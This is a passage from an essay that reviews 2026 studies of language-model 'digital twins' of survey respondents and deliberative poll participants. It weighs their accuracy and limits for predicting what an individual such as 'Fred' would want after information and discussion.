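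Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve when the accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model given their full histories predicts 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the second model correctly identifies who feels less in control. This would help a researcher comparing the two people, but not a helper who needs to know how either of them feels.

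The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the real person. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the model's answers by 0.175 on average and from the person's by 0.252. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help. The best correlation Peng and colleagues got from any version was 0.23.

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 and got the opposite result. Simulations given a person's interview and survey answers matched that person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the generic model. On survey questions with ordered answers, they estimated a correlation of 0.64 between the simulations' answers and people's real answers, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers two weeks apart. Their statistic adjusts for coarse answer scales, so it tends to be higher than Peng's, but that is unlikely to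 explain the whole difference.

The newer model may be part of the reason. But Park's simulations also had an easier task, because they predicted answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, while Peng's twins were tested on new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, likewise built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from it. Across 60 combinations of models and methods, the twins reached at best 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59, but the best of 60 scores usually overstates how well the method behind it works.

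Results are less impressive when models have to predict answers people gave later. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch people's answers from before 2023 to predict what the same people said later about different subjects. On the main task, with 500 people, GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right answer 48% of the time with no personal information, 51% with background facts, and 53% with background facts and the most relevant earlier answers. All the personal information together therefore raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Always giving the most common Dutch answer to each question might have done better than the 48%, since a model with no personal information doesn't necessarily pick that answer.

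Models show the same weakness on personality tests. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models often had low average errors while their predictions stayed close to those they would have made for people in general, with only a few exceptions.

### Where the mistakes fall

Jia and colleagues found that the models did worst on questions that divided people and on people with rare patterns of answers. We should expect this from models that lean towards typical answers. These are also the cases where a helper most needs a good model.

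The evidence on whether accuracy differs between social groups is more mixed. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Jia and colleagues found little difference by sex, age or type of household. In Park's richest simulations, the gaps in accuracy by education and income were under three percentage points, and no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. Only the gap by religious attendance was larger than in simulations given demographic facts alone. So collecting more information about individuals can reduce unfairness between groups, though it doesn't guarantee good predictions for unusual members of any group.

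Simulations are less accurate at predicting what people do in new situations. In Park's economic games, people decided how much real money to share or risk. The richest simulations were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. A two-hour conversation about someone's life apparently reveals a good deal about their opinions but very little about whether they will share money with a stranger.

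Familiar experiments can hide this problem. Peng's twins reproduced people's tendency to stick with a preselected option in a classic experiment that was probably in the model's training data, but they did not reproduce it in a newly designed experiment. Morris, Leff and Enns report a similar pattern for whole populations in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Their twins came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Morris, Leff and Enns work for a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result, but the result fits the academic findings.

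The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they modelled didn't. These were prediction errors, because the twins were supposed to give the answers people would give today. The extra knowledge came from the language model. A better-informed Fred would get those questions right too, but the twins' correct answers aren't a step towards extrapolation, because they don't show how his wishes would change if he learned the same facts.

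### Predicting views after information and discussion

Researchers can observe what people say after a few days of thought, though not what Fred would want after fifty years of it. In a deliberative poll, a representative group of people answer questions, read balanced material, discuss it with each other and with experts, and then answer again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to reveal what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. The second set of answers is much closer to an idealised preference than ordinary survey answers are.

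*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Each of its 498 agents had the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. Among the real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after three days of discussion. Among the agents, initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across six models, including GPT-6-sol. After the agents read summaries and debated, the majority wanted to stop construction in all six models. The final results were much the same when the agents couldn't see each other's arguments.

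Giving the agents the actual first answers of the people they simulated brought the agents' totals closer to the real ones, mostly because the agents kept the positions they were given. The real discussion was also much more extensive than the simulated one, with experts, moderators and three days to talk.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports a similar test with an American deliberative poll of 526 voters. After the event, participants were less hostile to the other party by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Simulated voters using GPT-5.1 read the same kind of balanced briefing and became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Those using Gemini 2.0 Flash became less hostile by 1.36 points, over six times the human change, and those using DeepSeek V3 hardly changed. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the GPT-5.1 and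 Gemini voters both became less hostile by 0.75 points. These models probably weren't reproducing the way people respond to political arguments.

These simulated voters had only 13 demographic facts each, so the test is weak evidence about models built from long interviews. Both studies also compare groups, and a group's average can stay the same while many of its members change their minds in opposite directions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three deliberative polls changed places relative to one another. Even a perfect forecast of the 59.2% wouldn't show which Koreans had been persuaded.

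The closest test on individuals involved much less thought than extrapolated volition would. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each subject. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, each simulated every participant.

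When the models received people's real starting views, five of the six showed no overall bias towards either side. Their predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The predicted views changed more often than people's real views did, but by smaller amounts. When the models estimated the starting views from demographics and personality instead, all six failed to predict the later views.

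Pohl and colleagues also asked participants and models to rank the comments by how convincing they were. The two sets of rankings were practically unrelated. This is a worse failure for extrapolation than the errors in predicting final views, because a helper has to know which arguments would persuade Fred to work out where they would lead him.

Nobody appears to have compared a model's predictions about particular people with what those people concluded after long deliberation. Researchers could do this by recording a prediction for each participant before a deliberative poll. They should also check whether the model predicts better than assuming that everyone will keep their first opinion, which requires no model and would have come very close to the Korean totals.

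### When a predicted answer is good enough

Even for Park's best results, each person gave a two-hour interview and answered well over a hundred survey questions before the model could predict the rest. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which tested twins of company finance chiefs, found that the twins did best when given a history of the executives' own answers, and warns that predictions would probably get worse if the executives stopped answering. So a model like this can reduce the number of questions a helper has to ask, but it still depends on people answering some.

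Whether a model's predictions are good enough depends on what happens when one is wrong. A model that matches 73% of answers could give Fred a decent first draft of a long questionnaire, since he would only have to correct about a quarter of it. If a helper used the model to make ten decisions without showing him, and the errors were independent, all ten would match his answers only about 4% of the time. Reusing answers he gave two weeks earlier would match all ten only about 10% of the time, though some of those mismatches would be Fred changing his mind.
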